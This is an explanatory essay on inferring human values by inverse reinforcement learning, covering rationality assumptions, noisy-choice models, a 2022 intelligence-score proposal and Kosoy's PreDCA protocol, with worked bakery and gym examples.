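# Modelling people as imperfect agents when inferring their values

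## Why inferring values requires an assumption about rationality

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a goal as a numerical score and a machine learns behaviour that scores well. In IRL, the behaviour is given and the score has to be inferred. Economists and psychologists have uses for this kind of inference, and so do companies that pick posts and advertisements from a user's past clicks. AI safety researchers hope to use it to learn human values more broadly. Nobody can write down everything people care about as a formula, but records of what people do are abundant, and IRL might recover the formula from them. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post for the AI Alignment Forum, name the computer scientist Stuart Russell as the most notable proponent of this approach. They also point out that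 nobody observes values directly. Inferring values from actions therefore requires an assumption about how well people pursue what they want.

A woman walks past a bakery on her way home from work every weekday. She buys a slice of cake on Fridays but not from Monday to Thursday. She also wants to lose weight, but the observer (the system trying to infer her values) sees only whether she buys cake.

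Her *policy*, usually written π, is the rule that determines what she does in every situation she may meet. In this case, she buys cake on Fridays and otherwise walks on. Her *utility function*, U, scores outcomes by how much she wants them. A *reward function* scores each step, and the rewards added up over time give the utility of the whole course of events. The observer wants to infer the utility function from the policy, but can't tell from the purchases whether the Friday cake is a weekly treat that she stands by on reflection or a lapse that she regrets by Saturday.

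### Bayes' rule for values

The standard way to reason from evidence to hidden causes is Bayes' rule. Applied to values it reads:

P(U | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | U) · P(U)

P(U) is the *prior*, the probability that the observer gives to a utility function before seeing the person act. P(behaviour | U) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed behaviour if the person has that utility function. The observer multiplies the two, then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the candidate utility functions add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, the observer's belief after seeing the behaviour. The sign ∝ ("proportional to") stands for the rescaling.

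The assumption about rationality enters through the likelihood. The observer has to decide how probable it is that someone who cares more about her weight than about cake would buy cake on a Friday. The utility function doesn't determine this probability, because it ranks the outcomes without specifying how reliably the person reaches the ones she ranks highest. Without an assumption about that reliability, the observer has no grounds for giving one utility function a higher likelihood than another. If the likelihood is the same for every utility function, it cancels when the observer normalizes, and the posterior equals the prior even after a year of watching the bakery.

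Collecting other kinds of evidence doesn't remove the need for an assumption about rationality. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) combines many sources of information about what people want, including demonstrations, comparisons between two robot movements, spoken instructions and switching a robot off. It treats each as a choice from a set of options that is approximately rational given what the person wants, so every new type of evidence still requires an assumption about how rational people's choices are.

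The observer must also choose the prior carefully. Suppose the observer considers three utility functions, called Weight, Cake and Friday. Under Weight, walking on is always better than buying. Under Cake, buying is always better. Under Friday, walking on is better from Monday to Thursday and buying is better on Fridays. Friday fits the record exactly, but so would any function constructed afterwards by assuming that the person wanted whatever she did. If the prior gives functions of that kind the same probability as the others, the observer will always end up favouring them.

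A *simplicity prior* is the usual defence in theoretical work. It gives each utility function the weight 2^(−K(U)), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U, so every extra bit halves the weight. The utility functions Weight and Cake have descriptions of about the same length. Friday's description includes an extra clause for the exception. If that clause adds five bits, Friday starts with 1/32 of the weight of either of the other two. A function that lists each of a year's purchases and non-purchases as a separate wish would start with almost no weight.

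This is difficult to apply in practice. K(U) depends on the language used to write the descriptions, and in an example this small, a change of language could easily outweigh five bits. No program can compute K(U) in general, either. Practical methods therefore use cruder priors with a similar tendency. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggested a prior concentrated around zero for problems in which most situations carry negligible reward. For problems in which only a few situations are goals, they suggested a prior with peaks at low and high values.

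### Assuming that the person never errs

The simplest assumption is that a person always does what is best according to her own utility function. Any utility function under which even one observed action was a mistake then has a likelihood of zero.

If the person had the Weight function, she would not have bought the cake on Friday, so that purchase gives Weight a likelihood of zero. Multiplying by the prior still gives zero, however simple or plausible the function seemed beforehand. Later behaviour cannot change this. She could walk past the bakery for the next ten years and Weight would stay at zero, because the likelihood of the whole record still includes that Friday. Cake also has a likelihood of zero, since she bought nothing on Monday. Only the Friday function remains, so the observer concludes that she wanted the cake. If that function had not been among the candidates, every candidate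 would have had probability zero and Bayes' rule could not have produced a posterior.

An observer who assumes that people are perfect agents has to conclude that they wanted the result of each mistake, and the more mistakes they make, the stranger their inferred desires become. Mistaken beliefs cause the same problem as weak will. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who travels to a café without knowing that it has closed. An observer who assumes the traveller is fully informed can't infer that they wanted a drink there, and has to explain the trip some other way, such as by a liking for walks.

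The assumption that people act optimally was reasonable in its original setting. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell introduced the first machine-learning methods for the problem, which they defined as finding a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". One use they had in mind was apprenticeship, in which a machine learns from a skilled performer, and there optimality is a fair approximation. They were more concerned that too many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that gives zero to everything makes every action optimal. They proposed favouring reward functions that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives. This rules out the all-zero function, but it also means that, among the functions that make the person's behaviour optimal, the observer prefers one that makes it optimal by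 a wide margin.

### The noisy-choice model

The most common repair keeps the idea that people aim at what they want and lets them miss. In the *noisy-choice model*, which many sources call Boltzmann rationality or softmax, the probability that a person in situation s takes action a is

P(a | s, U) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) measures how good the action is in the long run. Ramachandran and Amir define it as the reward in the present situation plus the expected value of everything that follows, with later rewards counting for somewhat less, assuming the person acts optimally from then on. For the slice of cake, Q combines the pleasure of eating it with its effect on her weight over the coming weeks. This definition is odd because it treats the person as fallible now but assumes she will make no mistakes later. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller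 and Goodman (2016) avoid this by computing an action's value on the expectation that the person's later choices will also be noisy. At the bakery, the two versions lead to the same predictions as long as one day's choice doesn't change the rewards available the next day.

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 every action has the same probability, so she is as likely to buy something at the bakery as to walk on. As β goes to infinity, the probability of the best action goes to one, which recovers the assumption of perfection. In between, better actions are more probable, and small mistakes are more probable than large ones. If walking on is better than buying by one unit of Q, she walks on 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 3. Doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β can only be interpreted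 relative to the scale of U.

If the better action each day has one unit more utility than the worse one, the three candidate utility functions give one week of her behaviour the following likelihoods.

| Utility function | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 | β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.031 | 0.077 | 0.039 | 0 |
| Cake | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0.000005 | 0 |
| Friday | 0.031 | 0.209 | 0.784 | 1 |

The purchase no longer rules out Weight. At β = 1, a week of data favours Friday over Weight by a factor of only 2.7, while the simplicity prior favours Weight by a factor of 32. The observer therefore still believes, at odds of about 12 to 1, that she cares about her weight and slipped. The all-zero function is no longer a problem either, because it gives every week the same probability, 0.031, which is well below the probability that Weight and Friday each give the observed week at β = 1.

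Ramachandran and Amir introduced this likelihood into IRL together with the Bayesian treatment, and described the parameter (α in their notation) as the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well. They showed that the earlier approach is a special case, because with a fully known optimal policy and a particular prior, the most probable reward function in their model is the one that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns. They also tested their method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 situations, using some simulated agents that had learned by trial and error but stopped short of the best policy, and others that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the agents' rewards considerably more accurately than Ng and Russell's. This is encouraging because neither kind of agent chose by the exponential rule, so the model helped even though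 it was inaccurate. But the new method both allowed for mistakes and averaged over many reward functions instead of selecting one, and the published results don't separate the two effects.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derives a similar rule in a different way. It looks for the distribution over behaviour that matches the observed behaviour on average and otherwise adds as few assumptions as possible. This distribution is also exponential, but it applies to whole courses of action, so the probability of a route from start to finish is proportional to exp(total reward of the route). The difference matters when routes branch. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The rule that goes action by action gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter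 each, even though the driver likes all three equally. The rule for whole routes gives each of them a third.

Ziebart and colleagues had a practical reason to allow for imperfection, since their data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, tracked over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back for testing, their model's most probable route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action rule and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gap between the two noisy models is small. The test also measured only route prediction, which a model can do well even if its learned weights for turns and side roads don't reflect what the drivers cared about.

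In the bakery example, the noisy-choice model gives each choice its own separate chance of error, so one slip makes no other slip more likely. A lapse that recurs every Friday doesn't fit that assumption. Each further Friday multiplies the odds in favour of the Friday function by 2.7, while the prior favours Weight by a fixed factor of 32. After three weeks the observer still leans towards Weight. After four the observer favours the Friday function, and after ten the odds are almost 700 to 1 that she wants cake on Fridays and has been getting what she wants all along. If she does regret it every Saturday, more data has made the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Evans and colleagues make the same point with a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. The observer switches sooner with a higher β (after two weeks at β = 3) and later with a lower one, which is one reason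 why experiments with a wrong β are worth running.

At β = 1, the observer assumes that the person gets about 27 choices in 100 wrong, which would be about 67 mistakes over 250 working days. Under the Friday function, she made none. Yet this function has the highest likelihood in the table at every β above zero, because in the noisy-choice model a utility function always gains likelihood when it puts the action the person took further ahead of the actions she passed up. An observer who is sure that people are imperfect might distrust a utility function under which this person hardly ever goes wrong. A suggestion from 2022 is that the likelihood should at some point start to fall as a utility function makes the person look closer to perfect.

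## The 2022 proposal to score the person's intelligence

The proposal appears in a footnote to *Finding Goals in the World Model*, which three people who go by Jeremy, Thomas and James posted in August 2022 while taking part in the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program. They asked how to align a much stronger version of EfficientZero, a system that learned to play video games by building a model of the game and searching that model for good moves. A strong enough successor would model the whole world, including the people in it. The scholars wanted to find one particular person in that model, infer her utility function, and have the search look for actions that score well by it.

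The proposal splits the observer into parts. The "Agentometer" searches the world model for agents and, together with a program that recognises the person, produces a probability distribution over her policy. The "Utiliscope" turns this into a probability distribution over utility functions. The module that chooses actions comes last, once the inferred utility function is good enough. Because the world model also predicts what the person would do in situations she has never met, the observer can use more than a year of purchases. It still needs an assumption about rationality, which the Utiliscope supplies as a score.

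### How the score works

The scholars call the score intelligence and write it g. It compares the person's policy with policies drawn at random:

g(π | U) = −log₂ P_{π′∼ξ} [ E_{e∼ζ} U(π′, e) ≥ E_{e∼ζ} U(π, e) ]

U(π, e) is the utility that the policy π produces in a possible world e. The observer isn't sure which world is real. In some worlds a weekly slice of cake makes the woman at the bakery heavier, and in others it makes no difference. The *world prior*, ζ, gives each world a probability, and E is the average over worlds, weighted by those probabilities. The *policy prior*, ξ, is the distribution from which the observer draws the random policies π′. The formula converts the chance that a random policy would serve U at least as well as the person's policy does into a score that goes up by one each time the chance halves.

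Ten working days at the bakery allow 2^10 = 1,024 different sequences of buying and walking on. Suppose that ξ makes them all equally likely and that U ranks one of them above the rest. A random policy then has a 1/1,024 chance of doing at least as well as the top-ranked one, which scores 10. A policy halfway down the ranking scores 1. If U is constant, every random policy ties with the person's, so the chance is 1 and she scores 0 whatever she does.

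The score has to count random policies that perform as well as the person's, as well as those that perform better. The proposal's explanation refers only to those that perform better, but no policy performs better than the best one, so on that reading the best policy's score would be infinite. Under a constant utility function, all policies perform equally well, so everybody's score would be infinite and the observer would conclude that people want nothing in particular.

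The scholars couldn't settle on a prior over worlds, ζ. If ζ is the AI's current beliefs, the test can fail, for instance when the person is about to die in every world the AI considers likely. If ζ is a simplicity prior, an agent can earn a high score by doing well in extremely simple and unrealistic worlds, because those carry most of the probability. They noted that Legg and Hutter's older measure of machine intelligence uses the simplicity prior.

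### From the score to a utility function

To infer values, the scholars multiply the simplicity prior by an exponential of the score:

P(U) ∝ 2^g(π | U) · 2^(−K(U))

Since g is minus a logarithm, 2^g is one divided by the chance that a random policy does as well as the person. An extra bit in the description of U is therefore offset only if it halves that chance. The proposal rightly puts "likelihood" in quotation marks when it uses the word for this factor, because 2^g measures how rare the person's level of success would be among random policies, not the probability of her behaviour given U.

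This example covers the woman's first two weeks, when she bought cake on both Fridays and no other day. The utilities and the five-bit penalty on the Friday function are the same as before.

| Utility function | Policies that do at least as well as hers | g | Prior weight | 2^g × prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 56 of 1,024 | 4.2 | 1 | 18.3 |
| Cake | 1,013 of 1,024 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.0 |
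| Friday | 1 of 1,024 | 10 | 1/32 | 32 |

According to *Finding Goals in the World Model*, the method should approach the person's real utility function even if she is irrational in many ways, because a mistake lowers g by less than an exception would add to the length of U. In the bakery example, this holds for one week. There are only 32 policies for that week, and six do at least as well as hers under Weight, so the exception for Fridays raises g by 2.6 but adds five bits to U. After two weeks the exception raises g by 5.8, and the observer wrongly concludes that she probably wants the cake. With the noisy-choice model at β = 1, the observer took four weeks to reach the same conclusion.

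That result depends on the policy prior, even when the behaviour and the candidate utility functions stay the same. The count of 1,024 treated each day's choice as independent, so every further Friday counted as a separate success. If ξ instead contains only the 32 rules that repeat from week to week, the exception raises g by 2.6 however long the record is, and the observer goes on believing that she cares about her weight. With independent choices over 250 working days, she scores 250 under Friday and about 73 under Weight, too large a gap for five bits of prior to offset.

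The scholars expected that simplicity and intelligence would need unequal weights, and suggested finding the weights by trial on simple agents whose goals are known. They also programmed a small example with a handful of utility functions, policies and environments, but gave no results from it.

### A utility function that copies the person

Any method that rewards a good fit between a utility function U and a person's behaviour has to deal with the utility function "do exactly what this person does". It assigns one unit of utility to the person's exact policy and zero to every other, so she maximises it perfectly. The simplicity prior is meant to keep this function from scoring highest.

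Under the copying function, no other policy does as well as the person's own, so the chance in the formula is the probability that ξ gives to π. If ξ is a simplicity prior, that probability is about 2^(−K(π)), where K(π) is the length of the shortest description of her policy. Her score is therefore about K(π). But a description of the copying function has to include the policy, so K(U) is also about K(π), plus a few bits for the instruction to copy. The two factors cancel and leave a weight of about one, or slightly less.

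A real goal can do much better. "Win at chess" takes few bits to describe once the rules are in place, and a random policy hardly ever beats a strong player. A strong player's g therefore far exceeds K(U). An ordinary table is extremely good at being exactly the table it is, but describing that goal means describing the whole table. The table example is from *PreDCA*, a summary of the work that the proposal's formula comes from.

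The cancellation needs a policy prior that favours simple policies. If ξ spreads its probability evenly over all sequences of actions, a person who makes N yes-or-no choices scores N under the copying function, however regular her behaviour is. Yet that function's description is still only about as long as her policy's. One reader of the summary pointed out that if the observer saw him take more actions than the number of bits needed to specify his brain, it would conclude that his utility function is to act exactly as that brain would. The same problem arose over 250 days at the bakery, where the Friday function is little more than a compressed copy of what the woman did.

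### The footnote on imperfect people

The scholars justify their formula with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which. The observer's world model, WM, gives a probability distribution over the person's policy π. Her utility function U has its own prior. Together π and U determine g exactly, since g is just the result of a calculation. The observer can't see g, because it doesn't know U, but the scholars assume that it has a noisy reading of g, which they call g′. This stands for what one knows in advance about the person's competence. Summing over the policies she might have gives

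P(U | WM, g′) ∝ P(U) · Σ_π P(π | WM) · P(g′ | π, U)

This network has no edge from U to π. In the noisy-choice model a person's values help to produce her behaviour, whereas here the two are connected only through g. Suppose someone at an archery range finds an arrow in the grass and doesn't know which of several targets the archer was aiming at. The arrow's position alone doesn't settle it, since a bad archer could have been aiming at any of them. If the finder learns that the archer is good, he should bet on a target close to where the arrow fell. The reading g′ helps identify the person's utility function in the same way.

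The result then depends on how P(g′ | π, U) varies with g. If it is proportional to 2^g, the result is the earlier formula, averaged over the policies the person might have. The researchers describe this choice as strong prior knowledge that the person's g is high. Because this likelihood keeps rising with g, a utility function by which she is perfect always scores higher than an equally simple one by which she is merely good. They add that a realistic likelihood would probably rise steeply with g and then start to fall past some point, because people are capable but make mistakes.

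They don't say where the peak should be, how steeply the likelihood should fall beyond it, or how to measure either. Their main formula still uses the exponential that only rises. They also don't argue that the fall follows from the knowledge it is meant to encode, though this link is less obvious than it sounds. In another footnote, they claim to avoid the grain-of-truth problem because they don't model the person as optimal. This problem arises when an agent's prior gives no probability to how others really behave.

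### Kosoy's protocol and its human range

The score and the formula come from Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, and the three scholars call their own version much less rigorous than hers. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel set out a theory in which an AI reasons about the universe from the outside, treating it as something that runs programs. The AI and people are among those programs. Kosoy and Appel define the "physicalist intelligence" of a program as minus the logarithm of the chance that a random policy incurs a loss no greater than the program's. This is the same score, because a loss is a utility with the sign reversed. They recommend simplicity priors for both ζ and ξ. They expect that no agent can reach an infinite score, but that agents with arbitrarily high finite scores should exist, because a program can search by brute force for a policy arbitrarily close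 to the best.

Kosoy then built an alignment protocol on this theory, PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). In this protocol, the AI first works out which programs the world is running by checking whether the world would look different if a given program had produced a different output. It rates how much of an agent each program is by g(π | U) − K(U), the score minus the length of the goal's description. Among the agents it looks for its *precursors*, the ones that could have prevented it from existing. It selects its user from these and acts to satisfy the utility function the user had before the AI started, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's mind.

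Many things are precursors, including a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. Kosoy was more worried about hypothetical superintelligences that might simulate the AI to mislead it about who made it. The protocol therefore narrows the candidates by requiring that the user be causally close to the AI when it starts and have a g in the range expected of a human being.

This human range resembles the falling likelihood in the scholars' footnote, since both treat an extremely high g as a bad sign. But Kosoy uses the range to decide who the user is. The probability of a utility function for a given agent still keeps rising with g, however high g gets, and the AI applies the range only after it has matched each candidate user with a utility function. If a contrived utility function made the woman from the bakery look superhuman, Kosoy's criterion would remove her from the list of possible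 users. Under the footnote's likelihood, she would stay on the list and the utility function would become less probable.

### Kosoy's earlier exchange with Christiano

Kosoy suggested the underlying idea before PreDCA, in an online discussion with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. At the time, she expected to have a rigorous measure of the intelligence of an agent A relative to a utility function U, written I(A, U), and proposed looking for the U that makes I(A, U) high. She thought people have such a U partly because of how they talk about their own biases. Someone who notices a bias in themselves usually thinks "it was stupid of me to do X", and doesn't conclude that they have no idea what they want. So people already divide their behaviour into a rational part and mistakes, and she hoped to make that division precise.

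Christiano doubted that maximizing I(A, U) would find a satisfactory utility function. He gave the example of a committee, for which the right answer seems to be the outcome of some bargain among its members, and asked why that outcome should match the preferences the committee satisfies most effectively.

Kosoy replied that if the members cooperate so well that no alternative would make one of them better off without making another worse off, their joint policy is optimal for some weighted sum of their utility functions. In a complicated enough situation, the observer would then find approximately that sum. Christiano thought this assumed the hard part was already done, since hardly any real committee has reached an efficient compromise. In his view, to infer that compromise from a committee's actual decisions, the observer would have to work out how the members would deliberate and then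 run the deliberation.

Kosoy then treated a single irrational person in the same way, as someone with limited computing power and odd starting beliefs. For example, a patient might be 90% sure that homeopathy works better than conventional medicine, then see a controlled trial that favours conventional medicine. The patient takes the homeopathic pill when in a hurry, but with time to think realises that the trial is relevant and takes the conventional one. A utility function that values taking whichever pill works explains both choices, so the observer can infer it even if the patient is nearly always in a hurry. Kosoy acknowledged that fitting a person's beliefs and utility function together invites overfitting, and that she had no complete solution.

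Christiano also had practical doubts. Kosoy proposed to train an inference algorithm on artificial agents with known utility functions and then apply it to people. Christiano objected that those agents and their surroundings would have to be about as complex as real people in the real world, and that anyone able to simulate such agents would already have the powerful AI that needed aligning. Kosoy answered that the agents and their surroundings need only be as complex as the AI's model of people. Christiano replied that the AI would notice if its simulated people lacked abilities that real people have, just as an AI can check a solved Sudoku without being able to solve one. He thought the approach should be at best a fallback if methods with more direct feedback failed.

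His committee example still applies to the 2022 formula. A high g shows that behaviour serves a goal unusually well compared with random policies. That is evidence of what someone wants only if the behaviour succeeds because they want it, which the formula cannot show.

### Finding the person among other agents

The difficulty arises when the observer looks at anything other than people. Jeremy, Thomas and James admit that their Agentometer might find many things that score higher than a human being and have a simpler goal, such as chess programs, evolution and thermometers. A thermometer that can show any of 20 readings at each of 20 temperatures has 20^20 possible policies, and only one is perfect. If all of them are equally likely, a thermometer that is always right scores 86, against 10 for the woman under the Friday function, and "match the temperature" is a short goal. The observer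 might also come up with hypothetical agents that are simple, powerful and hostile, and no one would want it to adopt their goals. They reply that the classifier that recognises the person may have to be very robust, and point out that Kosoy's search for precursors would do some of its work.

The observer first needs a list of candidates to score, but the scholars write that it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations inside a neural network's world model. The formula also requires replacing the person's policy with random ones inside the model to see what would happen. Kosoy's theory has a mathematical operation for finding which programs the world runs, and the scholars hoped that research into how networks represent things would provide a practical substitute. In his closing note, Jeremy calls this the key difficulty in carrying out the approach.

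A reader asked why, if researchers could extract a person's complete policy from a neural network, they couldn't extract her preferences too. One of the scholars answered that researchers would need less understanding if they used the intelligence score g. It measures how well a computation achieves goals, regardless of how the computation is built, so it should work even if the AI represents people in a way nobody would recognise. The step that proposes candidates can then be crude, since g is used to sort them afterwards. This answers the reader's point about recognising agents, but researchers still have to know where a computation begins and ends before they can swap it for another.

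People might also have no utility function to find. According to the scholars, if people are imperfect but fairly good maximizers of some utility function, a suitable prior should lead the observer to a close approximation of it. If they aren't, the method will return a simple utility function whose best outcomes the person would reject, perhaps because people score very poorly by the utility functions they would endorse. The scholars thought it more likely that people are fairly good maximizers, and regarded the question as an empirical one.

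Another reader warned that the observer infers policy and values at the same time, and that Stuart Armstrong's work shows a simplicity prior alone can't separate them. The reply was that the preference for high g supplies the missing assumption. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, accepted the criteria as simple and tractable but wanted the AI to model people the way they want to be modelled. The AI would then have to use what it learns about their preferences to choose its model of them. He had no formal version of this idea.

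### Later versions of the protocol

Kosoy had renamed her protocol Physicalist Superimitation by 2023 and has since renamed it Computational Superimitation. The AI starts from the user's policy and pursues the same goals significantly better than the user does. This version identifies the user by a tight causal loop between the user and the AI. For example, the AI might start up in a room with one person who can see everything it outputs and whom it can watch through a camera, so that no other agent interacts with it as closely in its early history.

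Kosoy also now prefers a different measure of agency, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. Instead of asking how rare it is for a random policy to do as well as π, it asks how long the description of such a policy has to be:

ADAM(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π under the utility function U. M sets the prior over worlds that the observer attributes to the agent, so the observer can explain a failure by unusual starting beliefs, with a penalty in bits. The copying function has no advantage here, because its description is about as long as that of the policy it copies.

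At the bakery, with M held fixed, the three utility functions score roughly the same. The simplest policy that does at least as well as the woman's is "never buy" under Weight, "always buy" under Cake and her own under Friday. The exception for Fridays adds about five bits each to the policy and the utility function, and these cancel. ADAM ranks one goal above another only in a world where doing well takes a complicated policy. A reader pointed out a flaw that remains even there. A program that searches by brute force for the best way to satisfy U can be very short, which keeps every agent's score low. Kosoy agreed and regards the formula as a toy model, to be replaced by one that also counts computing time. Neither version of ADAM lowers a utility function's score because the person satisfies it almost perfectly.

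She also points out a problem for any AI meant to improve on the person it learns from. The observer can presumably infer a utility function exactly only from an agent whose score is extremely high, and such an agent leaves the AI little to improve on. With an ordinary person, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel out whatever the AI gains by pursuing it more competently. She proposes giving the AI a different kind of advantage, such as hardware that runs computations faster than the person can. Even the case of a perfect agent turned out to be harder than she expected. She conjectured that any two computable utility functions with the same optimal policy must be equivalent in a certain local sense, but readers found counterexamples.

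The underlying theory required that running more computations never makes things worse. This would make the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, but people can easily imagine worse. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year after its publication, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory. She has since reported a solution that seems satisfactory to her.

Most of the current work of her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), is on more basic questions. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated request to fund a third researcher, lists the group's main subjects as learning from the compositional structure of the world, agents that reason about their own computations, and situations with several agents. It describes Physicalist Superimitation as one candidate among possible alignment protocols. The request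 was online in March 2026 and had raised nothing. The two 2025 papers listed on Kosoy's profile page, *Vanessa Kosoy*, are on learning theory.

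## When the likelihood should fall, with worked numbers

The footnote gives no derivation for the falling likelihood. The one below is new and has not been checked independently, though it uses little beyond the definition of g. It supports a fall only under a strict condition.

### From ability to likelihood

Suppose the person has utility function U. Her score under U is a random draw from the *ability distribution* p(g), which expresses the observer's belief about how well she serves her own values. Her policy is then a random draw from the policies with that score, in proportion to their probability under the policy prior ξ.

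The probability of one particular policy is therefore ξ(π) times the probability of its score, divided by the share of random policies that have the same score. High scores are rare among random policies. By the definition of g, half of them score at least 1, a quarter score at least 2, and a share of 2^(−g) score at least g, so their density at a score of g is proportional to 2^(−g). Dividing by 2^(−g) is the same as multiplying by 2^g, which gives

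P(π | U) ∝ ξ(π) · 2^g · p(g)

The factor ξ(π) is the same for every utility function, so it cancels when the observer compares them, leaving 2^g · p(g). This product rises with g if high scores become improbable for the person more slowly than they become rare among random policies, and falls if they become improbable faster.

The quantity 2^(−g) is a p-value, the probability that a person acting at random would do at least as well as the observed result. The density used above rests on a standard property of p-values, which *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) states in full. If no two outcomes tie, random action gives a p-value of 0.05 or less exactly 5% of the time, and likewise for every other threshold. With ties, it does so at most 5% of the time. The bakery example has ties, since 45 of the 1,024 ten-day sequences contain exactly two purchases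 and so do equally well under Weight. An exact calculation divides by those 45, whereas g counts all 56 that do at least as well. The difference is about a third of a bit, too small to matter in most of what follows.

### How steeply ability has to thin out

If p(g) is flat, only 2^g remains, the ever-rising rule in the scholars' main formula. An observer who uses that rule therefore believes that a person is as likely to score 200 as 5. This belief is inconsistent if scores have no upper limit, because a flat density over an unlimited range adds up to infinity. Kosoy's theory sets no such limit, so it has the same problem. Ramdas and Wang (2024) describe the same fact for statistical testing in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*. A proper likelihood ratio between some alternative and pure chance must average one when chance produces the data, but the reciprocal of a p-value, which is 2^g,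 has an infinite average.

So p(g) has to fall somewhere, but that alone doesn't make the likelihood fall. Suppose p(g) shrinks as 2^(−cg), where a larger c means high scores become improbable faster. The likelihood is then proportional to 2^((1−c)g).

| Ability distribution | Likelihood as g rises | What the observer believes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Flat up to a limit | Doubles with each point | All scores up to the limit are equally probable |
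| c = 1/2 | Doubles every two points | Usually does better than a random policy |
| c = 1 | Stays level | Scores exactly as a random policy would |
| c = 2 | Halves with each point | Usually does worse than a random policy |

The likelihood falls only if p(g) shrinks by more than half for every extra point of g. At c = 1/2, the observer thinks very high scores are very improbable, but a higher score still counts in favour of a utility function because high scores become rare among random policies faster than they become improbable for the person.

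The last row also shows why the footnote requires a rise before the fall. If c is above 1 over the whole range, the observer believes the person does worse by her own values than someone acting at random. A sensible ability distribution is flat or falls slowly over ordinary scores, and falls steeply only above them.

Statisticians already use the rules with c below 1. They call a function that turns a p-value into a legitimate measure of evidence against chance a *calibrator*. Shafer and colleagues discuss the family κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1, as do Ramdas and Wang. Substituting 2^(−g) for p and c for κ gives c · 2^((1−c)g), the rising likelihood from the table. Calibrators stop at κ = 1 because a smaller p-value must never count as weaker evidence against chance. That restriction makes sense when testing whether the person acts at random, but an observer who wants to know which of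 several goals she has doesn't need it.

Ramdas and Wang also give a calibrator for an observer who has no idea which κ to use. It averages the family over all values of κ from 0 to 1. Applied to the woman's first two weeks, it gives 21 for the Friday function and 1.7 for Weight, whereas the bare 2^g rule gave 1,024 and 18. Friday's advantage shrinks from a factor of 56 to about 12, which is less than the factor of 32 by which the simplicity prior favours Weight. The observer therefore still believes, at odds of about 2.6 to 1, that she cares about her weight and slipped. So a likelihood that never falls can correct the mistake that the scholars' formula made after two weeks, but it only postpones that mistake. Over 250 days the same calibrator favours Friday by more than 170 bits, while the simplicity prior favours Weight by only five.

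### When an exception pays for itself

Suppose a man is careful with money but pays each month for a gym he never visits, and consider two candidate utility functions for him. Under function A, he wants to save money. This function takes K = 4 bits to describe, and he scores g = 6 by it. Under function B, he wants to save money except on the gym, which he likes paying for. The exception adds three bits, so K = 7, but his habitual gym payments now count as something he wants instead of a mistake, which raises his score to g = 10.

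Under the ever-rising rule, A has a weight of 2^(6−4) = 4 and B has a weight of 2^(10−7) = 8. The observer therefore favours B, that the man enjoys paying for the gym, at odds of 2 to 1. Now let p(g) stay level up to g = 6 and then shrink by a factor of 2^c for each unit beyond it. A keeps its weight, and B's weight falls by a factor of 2^(4c).

| Ability distribution above a score of 6 | Weight of A | Weight of B | Result |
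|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 4 | 8 | B by 2 to 1 |
| c = 1/4 | 4 | 4 | Even |
| c = 1 | 4 | 1/2 | A by 8 to 1 |
| c = 2 | 4 | 1/32 | A by 128 to 1 |

In general, the observer adopts an exception when

(gain in g) + log₂ [p(new g) / p(old g)] > (cost in bits)

The logarithm corrects for ability. It is negative if the new score is less probable for the person than the old one. For the gym, the gain is 4, the correction is −4c and the cost is 3, so B wins only if c is below 1/4.

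At c = 1/2, A is already favoured by 2 to 1, even though the likelihood is still rising. The observer can reject this exception if the likelihood rises less steeply than 2^g. But the gain in g grows with the length of the record, while the penalty for the exception stays fixed. After 250 working days at the bakery, the scores are about 73 under Weight and 250 under Friday. An observer whose ability distribution starts to thin out at 73 then needs a c of at least 0.97 to reject the exception for Fridays. For any c below 1, a long enough record will lead the observer to accept the exception. If c is 1 or more, no exception that lifts the person beyond the turning point can raise the likelihood enough to outweigh its penalty.

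This makes the slope of p(g) matter more than the footnote suggests. "People rarely do that well" is compatible with any c above zero. An observer who watches someone for years needs to know whether people reach very high scores even less often than they would by chance alone.

### Why random slips never produce a fall

Most people would support the footnote with something like an error rate. Suppose a person faces ten yes-or-no choices and has a 20% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. She will most often make two mistakes, which happens 30% of the time, and will get all ten right only 10.7% of the time. It seems natural, then, to prefer a utility function that implies she made two mistakes to one that implies she made none.

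But the observer has seen one particular sequence of choices, so the likelihood of a utility function is the probability it gives that sequence. Two mistakes in ten choices can occur in 45 ways, with a combined probability of 30%, so each way has a probability of 0.67%. Ten choices with no mistakes can occur in only one way, with a probability of 10.7%. The observed sequence is therefore 16 times as probable under a utility function that makes every choice correct as under one that makes two of them mistakes.

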